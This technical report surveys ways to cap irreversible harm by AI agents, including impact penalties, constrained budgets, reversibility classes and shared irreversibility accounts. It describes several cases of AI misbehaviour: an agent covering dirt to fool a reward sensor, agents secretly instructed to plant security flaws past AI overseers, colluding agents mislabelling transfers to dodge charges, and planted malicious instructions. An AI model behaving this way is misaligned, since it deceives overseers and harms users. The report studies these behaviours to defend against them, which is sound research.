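For tasks where rewards are rare, Krakovna also suggests keeping the ordinary reward and restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. In the four-job case, every job earns a reward, so the baseline would restart each time and each lost plot would drop out of the comparison, much as it does with the stepwise baseline.

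Lindner and colleagues want a baseline that distinguishes the two kinds of undoing. For a task that involves reaching a goal, a designer with a causal graph of the environment can use it to identify the consequences of reaching that goal. The baseline would then discourage the agent from interfering with those consequences but leave it free to undo anything else. The agent could close the door behind it and would leave the vase alone. They do not settle how to extend this to tasks without a goal state, and they call offsetting an unsolved problem.

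### A hundred vases for less than the price of two

Even if the agent is penalized exactly once for each loss, the penalties may not add up to the correct total. This report's own calculation uses a room with n vases, where the agent can walk anywhere and a broken vase stays broken. It measures deviation from a stepwise inaction baseline using relative reachability, undiscounted and averaged over all states.

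As with the plots earlier, each break halves the number of states the agent can still reach. The first therefore costs 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. After k breaks the agent has paid

1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ᵏ = 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

The total penalty never reaches 1, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. The eleventh broken vase adds about a thousandth as much penalty as the first, however many vases are in the room.

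In the reserve, this can produce the opposite of what a budget produces. Suppose the state records only which plots are intact, and the weight is 20. The first lost plot then costs 10, the second 5, the third 2.5 and the fourth 1.25. A constant charge of 10 would make the agent do every job slowly, because a fast job would cost 5 on average and earn only 4 more. With falling charges, working backwards from the last job gives a different policy:

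- The agent does the first two jobs fast.
- If it has lost nothing by then, it does the last two slowly.
- If it loses a plot on either of the first two jobs, it does all the remaining jobs fast.

This agent stops being careful after its first loss, whereas an agent with a strict budget slows down. It risks the first loss because working fast afterwards incurs little further penalty. It loses an average of 1.75 plots per run.

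Raising the weight doesn't solve the problem. The designer would need a weight of 8,192 to get a penalty of 8 for the tenth plot, and the penalty for the first plot would then be 4,096.

Attainable utility with one auxiliary reward for each of n vases gives every break a penalty of 1/n, whether it is the first or the last. These penalties add up correctly, but their size depends on n. With a weight of 40, the penalty per plot is 10 in a reserve with four plots and 0.4 in a reserve with a hundred.

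The important difference is what the designer averages over. Krakovna and colleagues point out that attainable utility can reproduce relative reachability if there is one auxiliary reward for each state. Each break then again adds half the penalty of the previous one. Conversely, weighting the states can make relative reachability additive. If all the weight is divided equally among the n states in which exactly one vase is intact, each break makes one of them unreachable and adds a penalty of 1/n. But the designer has to identify the vases to pick out those states.

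Krakovna and colleagues also suggest averaging over a set of representative states to save computation. This would affect the penalty for later harm too, even if the designer did it only for speed.

The learned measure of Rahaman and colleagues is additive by construction. It penalizes the rise in a single number, and the rise from no broken vases to two equals the rise from none to one plus the rise from one to two. In a seven-by-seven grid, the number stayed flat as the agent moved around and rose by roughly the same amount each time a vase broke. These jumps were still clearly visible when the observations contained random noise. But when Rahaman and colleagues added a clock, the network partly learned to track the clock, and the number rose on every step. Such a measure would penalize an agent for the passage of time as well as for broken vases.

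### Why correct charges still set no limit

Suppose the designer solves all these problems, and the agent receives a penalty of exactly 7 for each plot it destroys, applied once, no matter when it destroys the plot. A fast job then earns 4 more reward than a slow one and incurs an average penalty of 3.5, so the agent does every job fast. In a thousand runs it destroys about 2,000 plots, if the reserve has that many, and the penalty per plot stays at 7 however few remain.

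This is the fixed penalty from the earlier comparison, with its threshold at 8. An impact penalty has the same weakness even when it measures harm perfectly, because the agent continues as long as each job's reward exceeds its penalty. Krakovna and colleagues chose to accept this weakness because they considered constraints too inflexible for harm that nobody can specify in advance.

Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can take the agent straight from doing nothing to being unsafe. They cite Armstrong and Levinstein, who argue that the useful range can be very small and hard to find safely. The four-job case has hardly any useful range, because the agent jumps from one extreme to the other at a weight of 8, even if the designer lowers the weight in tiny steps.

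Lowering the weight gradually works better when the danger is a single, very damaging act. Suppose a sensible plan earns 4 and has an impact of 1, while a disastrous plan earns 10 and has an impact of 10. The sensible plan becomes worthwhile when the weight falls below 4, and the disastrous one becomes more attractive only below 2/3. A designer who keeps halving the weight until the first useful behaviour appears will stop before the disastrous plan becomes more attractive. But when harm accumulates, the disaster is the sensible plan repeated many times, and each repetition is worthwhile at the same weight as the first.

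### Putting a limit on the impact score

The obvious way to add a cap is to treat the impact score as the cost in a constrained decision process. Lindner and colleagues come close to this by interpreting the penalty weight as the Lagrange multiplier of an implied constraint. But the four-job case showed that the right multiplier alone doesn't keep an agent within a constraint, so the designer has to state the limit and enforce it.

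The limit works only if the score adds up permanent harm correctly. Suppose the designer wants to allow one lost plot per run of four jobs, no matter which job it happens on, and limits each run's total score.

| Score | Limit needed to allow one loss | What else the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| One per lost plot, stepwise baseline | 1 | Nothing more |
| One per lost plot, inaction baseline | 4 | Two losses, if they come late enough |
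| Relative reachability, stepwise baseline | 1/2 | Nothing more |

With the inaction baseline, one loss on the first job uses up the whole limit of 4, but two losses, on the third and fourth jobs, use only 3 (2 + 1). The limit therefore has the same bias towards late harm as the penalty.

Relative reachability becomes hard to use when the designer wants to allow more than a few losses, a problem the table doesn't show. A limit of 0.99 allows six, and a limit of 1 allows any number. To allow exactly a hundred, the designer would have to set the limit at 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰, which ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to 1.

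The designer also has to store the total separately between runs, as with a listed cost. Each new run and all three baselines start from the damaged reserve, so the new run's score leaves out earlier losses.

One advantage of a cap over a penalty here is that an agent well below its limit gains nothing by undoing its work, so it has no reason to reopen the sluice. But if the dry plot keeps adding to the score, the agent may reopen the sluice so that it can do more fast work within the limit.

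Units of reachability aren't intuitive, so a designer would probably have to try several limits. The policies in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) take the limit as an input, so they don't need retraining when it changes. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, the method matched or beat the alternatives on all six speed-limit tasks and beat them by a wide margin on all sixteen navigation tasks. It also reduced the expected excess compared with a version that ignored risk. Those tests limited quantities defined by the benchmark, not an impact score, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would handle one.

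### Limiting the sacrifice instead of the harm

Another approach, proposed in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), puts the task first and side effects second. The agent works out the best it could do on the task, then reduces side effects as far as possible while giving up no more than a stated amount of task performance, called the slack.

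In the four-job case, the best possible reward is 40. With a slack of 8, the agent has to earn at least 32 on average, so it does two jobs fast and loses one plot on average. This matches the budget only because of the numbers in this example. If fast work destroyed a plot three times in four, the agent would still do two jobs fast and would lose 1.5 plots on average. The slack limits how much reward people give up for safety, but it does not limit the harm.

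Saisubramanian and colleagues have the agent learn a penalty for side effects during deployment, from human feedback or its own exploration, so nobody has to list the side effects in advance. They report that this reduced side effects, but that different kinds of feedback introduced different biases into what the agent recognised as a side effect. When the harm is permanent, an agent that learns by exploring also has to cause some of it first. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to side effects that arise from interactions between agents. It found in two test domains that agents reduced these side effects more when they worked together.

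A designer can also reverse the order and put harm first, using slack as defined in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). At each stage, the method keeps only the policies within ε of the best value for the current objective, then optimizes the next objective among them. If the first objective is to lose as few plots as possible and ε is one plot, the remaining policies lose, on average, at most one plot more than necessary. The best of these policies earns 32, the same as under the budget.

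The agent can always meet this kind of limit. If slow work also destroyed a plot 1% of the time, the agent would lose at least 0.04 plots on average, and the limit would be 1.04. But the limit rises with the unavoidable harm. If slow work destroyed a plot 30% of the time, the limit would be 2.2 plots on average, so the agent could do every job fast, even if the reserve could withstand the loss of only one plot.

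Slack and budgets are closely related mathematically. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites a result by Pineda and colleagues that a constrained decision process can be rewritten as a sequence of ranked problems with slack. Both approaches also have to account for what has already happened. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an older algorithm, which compares expected reward with a fixed threshold, can't account for the reward the agent has already received. An agent that did the same with harm would compare only its future losses with the budget, so after destroying a plot it would act as though the whole budget remained.

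### A weight that responds to harm

In the method they published in May 2026, Overman and Bayati replace the fixed weight with the self-adjusting one described in the previous section. Their theorem bounds the average harm per step, and multiplying it by the number of steps T gives a bound on the total:

total harm ≤ αT + (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1

Here α is the target rate, λ₀ is the starting weight, η is the step size, and λ̄ is a weight so high that the agent always takes its cautious default action. The harm on each step is between 0 and 1. Only the first term grows with time. With a target of 5%, the agent may do 500 units of harm in 10,000 steps and 5,000 in 100,000, plus the fixed amount from the other two terms.

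Setting the target to zero removes the growing term. The weight then never falls, and the total harm stays below (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 however long the agent runs. With λ̄ at 2, a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.5, the agent can do at most 5 units of harm in its lifetime. This bound follows from the theorem and would turn the method into a kind of lifetime budget. To set the budget in advance, though, the designer would need to know λ̄, which depends on every situation the agent might face. The agent would also become more cautious after each loss and stay that way, even if the loss was bad luck.

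Overman and Bayati tested targets from 1% to 25% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the agent that wrote the most thorough patch had secret instructions to include a security flaw. Ten overseers, each a separate call to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every patch after seeing it alongside four randomly chosen files. The default was the lowest-effort patch, which never contained a planted flaw.

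| Target | Patches used that contained a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flaws followed the target closely, but at a target of 5%, the agent solved only about half as many problems as it did without a penalty, and barely more than if it had always used the default. In another test, the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. The method kept the rate within about two percentage points of the target, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold went far over it.

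At a target of 5%, the agent used 15 flawed patches in 300 problems, and at the same rate it would use 150 in 3,000. People can usually repair a security flaw once they find it. If each flaw were permanent, like a destroyed plot, the damage would keep accumulating even if the agent stayed close to its target.

The guarantee assumes a harmless default action, overseers that score every other action differently from it, a finite number of situations and actions, and an agent that observes the harm after every step. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee still holds if observations are delayed by a bounded number of steps, but a delay of D steps adds D to the bound on total harm. If plots die a week after the machine drives over them, and the machine does 40 jobs a week, the bound rises by 40 plots.

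The bound is much weaker when the overseers' scores barely distinguish harmful actions from the default. If a harmful action looks better to the agent than the default by at most 1, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by at least 0.5 in total, a weight of 2 is enough to stop it. If the scores differ by only 0.01, the weight may have to reach 100. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting weight of 0, the bound then allows about 1,000 units of harm before the weight gets that high.

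### What the score leaves out

Capping an impact score or adjusting its weight does not ensure that the score measures harm. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction releases mostly oxygen and another releases a smaller mass of toxic waste, so the agent chooses the toxic one. If the penalty's weight is high, the agent shuts the plant down, and if it is low, the agent risks poisoning the neighbours. No weight gives the result people want, and a cap on the mass of waste would fail in the same way.

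Impact penalties apply to good effects too. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that discovered a free way to capture carbon dioxide would have a reason not to use it. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* makes a similar objection, and adds that side effects are hard to separate from an action's other effects.

They also worry about environments in which small disturbances grow. A machine driving across a field may change the weather a month later. An agent that can predict this incurs a large penalty for every movement, and the penalty grows as its predictions improve. A high penalty weight stops the agent from doing anything, but a weight low enough to let it move may also let it do real damage, because the penalty doesn't distinguish a changed breeze from a hurricane. Under a cap, the agent could use up its whole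 allowance on the weather before it touched a plot.

Describing the world in less detail, as Armstrong and Levinstein suggested, would help, but even a coarse description would show some of these changes. Lindner and colleagues prefer another of Armstrong and Levinstein's ideas, comparing probabilities instead of single histories. A field that has had a machine in it and one that hasn't may have different weather on a given day but almost the same chance of a storm. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that worked this way.

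Krakovna answered some of these concerns in the discussion below her post. She argued that a baseline is only meant to filter out changes the agent didn't cause, and that the deviation measure should distinguish serious effects from trivial ones. Hitting a pedestrian destroys more options than scaring a pigeon into the air, so a measure based on options penalizes it more. A critic asked whether any such measure could reproduce how people value humans, cats and pigeons. Krakovna agreed that impact penalties would probably need some knowledge of what things mean to people, but thought agents might learn much of it by observing the world.

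The agent's own options are a poor guide to harm far away from it. Another participant noted that a vase on the other side of the planet would never affect what the agent could achieve, so breaking it would incur no penalty. Similarly, a machine that can finish its jobs equally well on bare ground loses no options when the animals in the reserve lose their habitat. For this reason, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* that a penalty should explicitly include what others can still do.

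Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent could treat a high impact score as a reason to ask the designer before acting. The score wouldn't have to be accurate for this use. A false alarm about the weather would take a minute of someone's attention, and a correct one about the stream could come before the machine packed down the bank.

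## Who sets the budget, and what should each harm be charged?

Every method so far needs at least one number from outside the algorithm. A constrained decision process needs a budget, a fixed penalty needs an amount per unit of harm, and an impact penalty needs a weight, which researchers have mostly found by trying several values. Multiplier methods calculate the penalty per unit of harm, but they do so to fit a budget somebody chose.

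To set a budget for the reserve, someone has to estimate how many plots the animals can lose and still survive, which a biologist could do from field data. The right penalty for losing a plot depends on how much extra work would justify the loss, and therefore on how much people value the work. Before choosing either number, someone has to decide what counts as harm, and critics of constraints think this is the real difficulty.

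### Do prohibitions carry over better than goals?

Critics argue that a designer can get a cost function wrong just as easily as a reward. Ray and colleagues reply with an untested conjecture that prohibitions should carry over between tasks better than goals do. They reason that learning algorithms usually need less data when searching a narrower set of possibilities, and that dividing instructions into "do"s and "don't"s narrows the search.

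Some evidence comes from inverse constrained reinforcement learning, in which a program infers from an expert's demonstrations what the expert is avoiding. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares a learned constraint with a learned penalty. A constraint that rules out a state still applies in a new environment, whatever its rewards, but a penalty keeps the agent away only if the new rewards are small enough. A fixed penalty per plot therefore needs resetting whenever the rewards change.

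*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested this kind of transfer on simulated robots. The program learned constraints from a four-legged robot, then applied them to the same robot with two legs disabled and to a different robot with a different reward. Agents trained with these constraints performed as well as the experts. Agents trained with constraints from two comparison methods earned less reward than an agent with no constraints, so mistakes in learned constraints can transfer too.

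The rule for counting harm carries over, but the budget may still have to change, because losing one plot matters more in a reserve of five plots than in a reserve of five hundred. Demonstrations can't determine the budget by themselves either. If a designer doubles both the budget and every cost, the same policies remain acceptable, so the expert's behaviour fits both versions equally well, and a person has to choose the unit of cost.

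### The robot that covered the dirt

A small experiment from October 2026 illustrates how much a designer may need to know to write the cost. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can move, vacuum or put a rug over dirt, and it has to empty each unit of dirt into the bin before picking up another. The designer wants dirt in the bin, but the reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. Covering or vacuuming a patch of dirt raises the count by one.

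Osei first checked that the sensor couldn't distinguish honest work from cheating. Over 20 random layouts, a scripted policy that covered all the dirt scored 24.0 and delivered nothing. An honest policy scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units on average.

An agent trained for 500 runs on the sensor's count cheated in its final test, covering two patches of dirt and delivering nothing. Osei then added a penalty of 1 each time the agent covered dirt and a penalty of 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the run ended. The training reward subtracted twice this penalty, so covering a patch gained 1 and lost 2. After 800 runs, the new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. Both agents had a final sensor score of 23.

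Despite the paper's title, this method is a fixed penalty with a weight of 2, not a constraint. Osei does propose a constrained version, based on an identity that holds in this environment:

rise in sensor score = units delivered + total cost

Every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or still with the agent, and each unit in the last two places adds 1 to the total cost. If that total could never exceed K, the number of deliveries in every run would be at least the rise in score minus K. Osei did not test such a cap. A cap also wouldn't make the agent do any work, because an agent that does nothing has no rise in score and no cost.

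The identity also supports the critics. Anyone who can record the cost can subtract it from the rise in score to get the exact number of deliveries, which the designer supposedly couldn't measure. The cost function therefore had to contain all the information the reward lacked. Osei had to know in advance about both ways of cheating and be able to detect each one.

The agent also needed 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent drifted back towards delivering nothing. The first agent had no demonstrations and 300 fewer training runs, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the penalty alone helped.

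The penalty also didn't remove all the cheating. The second agent finished with a cost of 1 although it had covered nothing, so it must have ended the run carrying dirt. Osei nonetheless reports that it abandoned no dirt, and attributes the unfinished work to the agent moving back and forth near the edges of the grid. Discounting may also have contributed, because with a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is at least 14 steps away counts for less than the 1 the agent gains by picking up the dirt. These results come from a single layout, so it isn't known whether the fix works on others.

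### What a year's delay is worth

Even if a designer lists the right harm and measures it perfectly, a penalty equal to the average damage can be too small when the loss is permanent and people will soon know more about the value of what was lost. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by Claude Henry in the same year introduced this idea, which economists now call quasi-option value.

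Suppose clearing a plot earns 7. The value of leaving it uncleared is unknown, but a survey next year will put it at either 0 or 12, with equal probability. The owner can clear the plot now, commit to never clearing it, or wait for the survey. Assume that waiting a year costs nothing.

| Choice | If the plot is worth 0 standing | If it is worth 12 standing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 7 | 7 | 7 |
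| Keep for good | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Wait, then decide | 7 | 12 | 9.5 |

Clearing the plot now is worth 7 − 6 = 1 more on average than keeping it for good. Waiting is worth 3.5 more, because half the time the owner clears a worthless plot and gains 7, and half the time the owner keeps it and gains nothing. An owner who compared only the first two rows would clear the plot now and give up 2.5 on average.

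Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes this value as the difference between two averages:

E[max(clear, keep)] − max(E[clear], E[keep]) = 9.5 − 7 = 2.5

The first term assumes that the owner learns the plot's value before choosing, and the second that the owner chooses knowing only averages. The difference is never negative, because the owner can always ignore the survey. The formula doesn't assume that the owner dislikes risk. Fisher shows that the same formula gives the value of being able to delay a business investment, a problem that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made well known.

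Suppose an agent decides whether to clear the plot, and the designer charges it 6, the average standing value. Clearing earns 7, so the agent clears immediately. The right charge is 9.5, the average value of waiting, which the owner gives up if the agent clears now. That charge depends on what clearing earns as well as on the plot. If clearing earned 10, waiting would be worth 11, so a designer can't look up the right charge in a table of plots.

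Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, concludes from this theory that systems built to maximise expected value commit to irreversible acts too early. That conclusion is too broad, because 9.5 is itself an expected value. If the agent plans over both years and knows that next year's charge will be either 0 or 12, it expects to gain 1 by clearing now and 3.5 by waiting, so it waits. It clears too early if its setup leaves out the chance to learn, either because its run ends this year or because the designer gives it a fixed charge of 6 and no way to learn more.

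Clearing now would be better than waiting if a year's delay reduced the earnings from clearing by more than 5. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone cleared the land.

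This last assumption often fails for a learning agent. Suppose a hundred plots all have the same unknown value, and the owner can learn it only by clearing one. Clearing one plot gains 1 on average, and what the owner learns raises the average gain from each of the other 99 from 1 to 3.5. A small permanent loss can then be worth accepting for the information, but clearing all hundred at once would leave no plots on which to use it.

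Few studies have measured how large the effect is in practice. The OECD describes a study by Bulte and colleagues (2002) of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn for a year before committing accounted for more than 75% of what respondents would pay for improvements.

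The budget should therefore start low. If the survey finds that the plots are worthless, the designer can raise the budget next year and lose little. If the designer starts with a generous budget and the plots turn out to be worth 12 each, lowering it won't restore the plots already lost.

### Which software actions can people undo?

Agents built on language models now make payments, delete data and deploy code. Nobody can count all the resulting harm in plots, so several papers from 2026 first sort actions by whether they are reversible. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes.

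| Class | Example | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file | Nothing, because nothing changed |
| Reversible | Creating a file | Deleting the file |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket, sending an email | Paying a cancellation fee, sending a correction |
| Irreversible | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data | No remedy exists, or it costs too much |

The term "compensable" comes from database research, where a long transaction that fails halfway may need a second action to compensate for the first. Zhai and colleagues point out that a better planner can't remove the cost of compensation once the agent has acted. People can lower that cost only by changing the tools, such as by adding a way to cancel, or by having the agent do the irreversible steps last.

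*Task-State Governance* (2026) uses three similar classes for agents that operate a computer screen: reversible, compensatable and irreversible. Before an agent rolls back its work, the user sees a list of the effects it can't undo, so that the user doesn't expect an "undo" button to reverse everything.

These schemes treat a message sent by mistake as something the agent can make up for with a second message. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) instead puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, the most severe of its five classes (R0 to R4), because deleting or correcting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. Whether this matters depends on the content, since a correction is a good remedy for a wrong meeting time but not for a leaked password.

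Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. Even then, restoring the earlier state can do new harm. In their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes somebody else had made in the meantime. Deleting a database table the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had added since, and the database then looked just as it had before the agent acted.

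They classified 536 tools that agents can call and put 115 of them in R4. The labels are only drafts. Sufi, a co-author, reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. He agreed with 75 of the labels, and rated 67 tools more severely and six less severely. Some of the differences came from questions the definitions leave open, such as whether to count every notification as a disclosure. If even a co-author agrees with only half the labels he reviewed, a charge based on such labels will depend heavily on who assigns them.

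*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) converts such classes into a score. A person records how each tool's effects can be reversed and how much each remedy fails to recover, such as the share of a fare kept as a cancellation fee. A fully reversible action scores up to 1, an irreversible one scores 0, and a compensable one scores 1 minus the loss, with the result multiplied by the person's confidence in the entry. The program refuses any tool call that scores below 0.80.

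A sequence of actions gets the score of its worst step, so the score doesn't reflect the total harm. If cancelling a booking loses a tenth of the fare, a hundred bookings score 0.9, the same as one booking, although cancelling them all would cost ten fares.

Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service with six language models in three fields. Average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and field. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the models, but on retail tasks it fell from 0.455 to 0.213 for gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models. They caution that task reward doesn't measure how much harm the program prevented.

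### Fifty buyers and one account

A check on each action can also fail when many agents act at once. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulate fifty software agents that buy supplies for one company. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 per order, and there is a limit on how often it can buy. The company tolerates losing up to $250,000 per trading day, counting only the part of each purchase price that it can't recover. Then a supplier's price alert gives all fifty agents a reason to buy at the same time.

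Every purchase stayed within the individual limits, but the total loss exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 simulated runs. The excess grew with the number of agents.

| Number of agents | Average loss with individual limits only, as a multiple of the tolerance |
|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 48 |

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compare this with a shared account, which they call an irreversibility budget. Before each purchase, a trusted program separate from the agents charges the account 52% of the price. The actual loss exceeds that share only one time in twenty. The program refuses any purchase that would take the total charged above $250,000. Losses stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs, and averaged about 48% of it for every number of agents.

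The 0.48 comes from charging 52% of the price when the company loses only 25% on average. A full account of $250,000 covers about $480,000 of purchases, on which the average loss is about $120,000. The remaining $130,000 or so is a safety margin.

A circuit breaker that stopped all purchases once the observed loss reached $250,000 did worse. The final loss was 1.03 times the tolerance when losses were observed instantly, and 2.2 times when the observation delay was as long as the burst of buying. A circuit breaker, like a multiplier that rises after harm, responds only to losses that have already happened.

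The shared account allowed all routine purchases before the alert but only 14% of the purchases the alert triggered. Once the account was full, it also blocked ordinary purchases until the next period. A person could approve exceptions, which the program recorded separately. Allowing up to 50 exceptions per period restored 93% of the later activity and added $75,000 to the company's exposure. Doubling the budget instead let losses exceed the tolerance in up to 33% of runs.

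This is a simulation of an account that a program keeps while agents are running, not a training method. The agents don't learn to save the shared budget for valuable actions, as an agent can when the remaining budget is part of its state, so whichever agent asks first uses it up. Smaller accounts inside the shared one help. When one group of agents misbehaved, giving that group its own smaller limit raised the share of work that an innocent group completed from 48% to 89%.

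The account also resets each period. That suits a company that can earn back earlier losses, but an attacker who spread transfers over three periods got 72% of them through. An account for permanent harm should never refill automatically.

### When the prices are wrong

The account guarantees only that total charges stay within the budget. Actual losses stay within the budget only if the charges are high enough, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested three ways the charges could be too low.

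The first test halved the charges. At 26%, a full account covers about $960,000 of purchases, with an average loss of about $240,000. That average is just below the tolerance, and 32% of runs exceeded it by chance. Charging four times the correct amount caused no such harm, but the agents completed only 5% of the value they proposed. A charge that is too high is easier to notice because people complain about refused purchases, while one that is too low goes unnoticed until losses occur.

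Second, agents working together labelled final transfers as refundable, which carried a lower charge. Losses then exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. The proposed defence has the trusted program assign the labels and charge anything it doesn't recognise at the highest matching rate. This defence still depends on the kind of labels that Sufi and the draft registry often disagreed on.

Third, the price alert also made the purchases harder to reverse, so the company recovered 25% of the price instead of 75%. If the recovery rate fell this far for every purchase in a full account, the loss would be about $360,000. In the simulation it fell only for purchases in the burst, and 59% of runs went over budget. Raising the charge during a burst works only if the program detects the burst almost at once. With a delay of five steps in a burst of fifty, 39% of runs still went over budget, and with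 a delay of ten, the detector was useless.

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, reaches a similar condition by mathematics. Chen charges each action for the risk it adds compared with a safe default that a contract fixes in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. If E is the exposure so far and an action adds ΔE, the charge is

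Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E),

where Φ is a function that turns total exposure into a total charge. The charges for a series of actions add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, so an agent can't pay less by splitting a large action into small ones. If Φ(E) = E² and E counts lost plots, the first plot costs 1, the second 3 and the third 5. Each loss then costs more than the last, the reverse of what happened with relative reachability. But an agent can still escape the higher charges by moving some of its actions to a separate account, just as several machines could each use a full budget in the same reserve.

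Chen proves that if a program refuses every action whose charge exceeds the remaining budget, the total risk stays within the original budget with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that, with the same probability, every charge is at least as high as the true added risk. A shared trigger can make the charges for many actions too low at once.

Such triggers seem to be common. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks and found that which external action an agent took depended mainly on the task rather than the agent. When runs on different tasks met the same planted malicious instruction, an average of 84% took the same external action.
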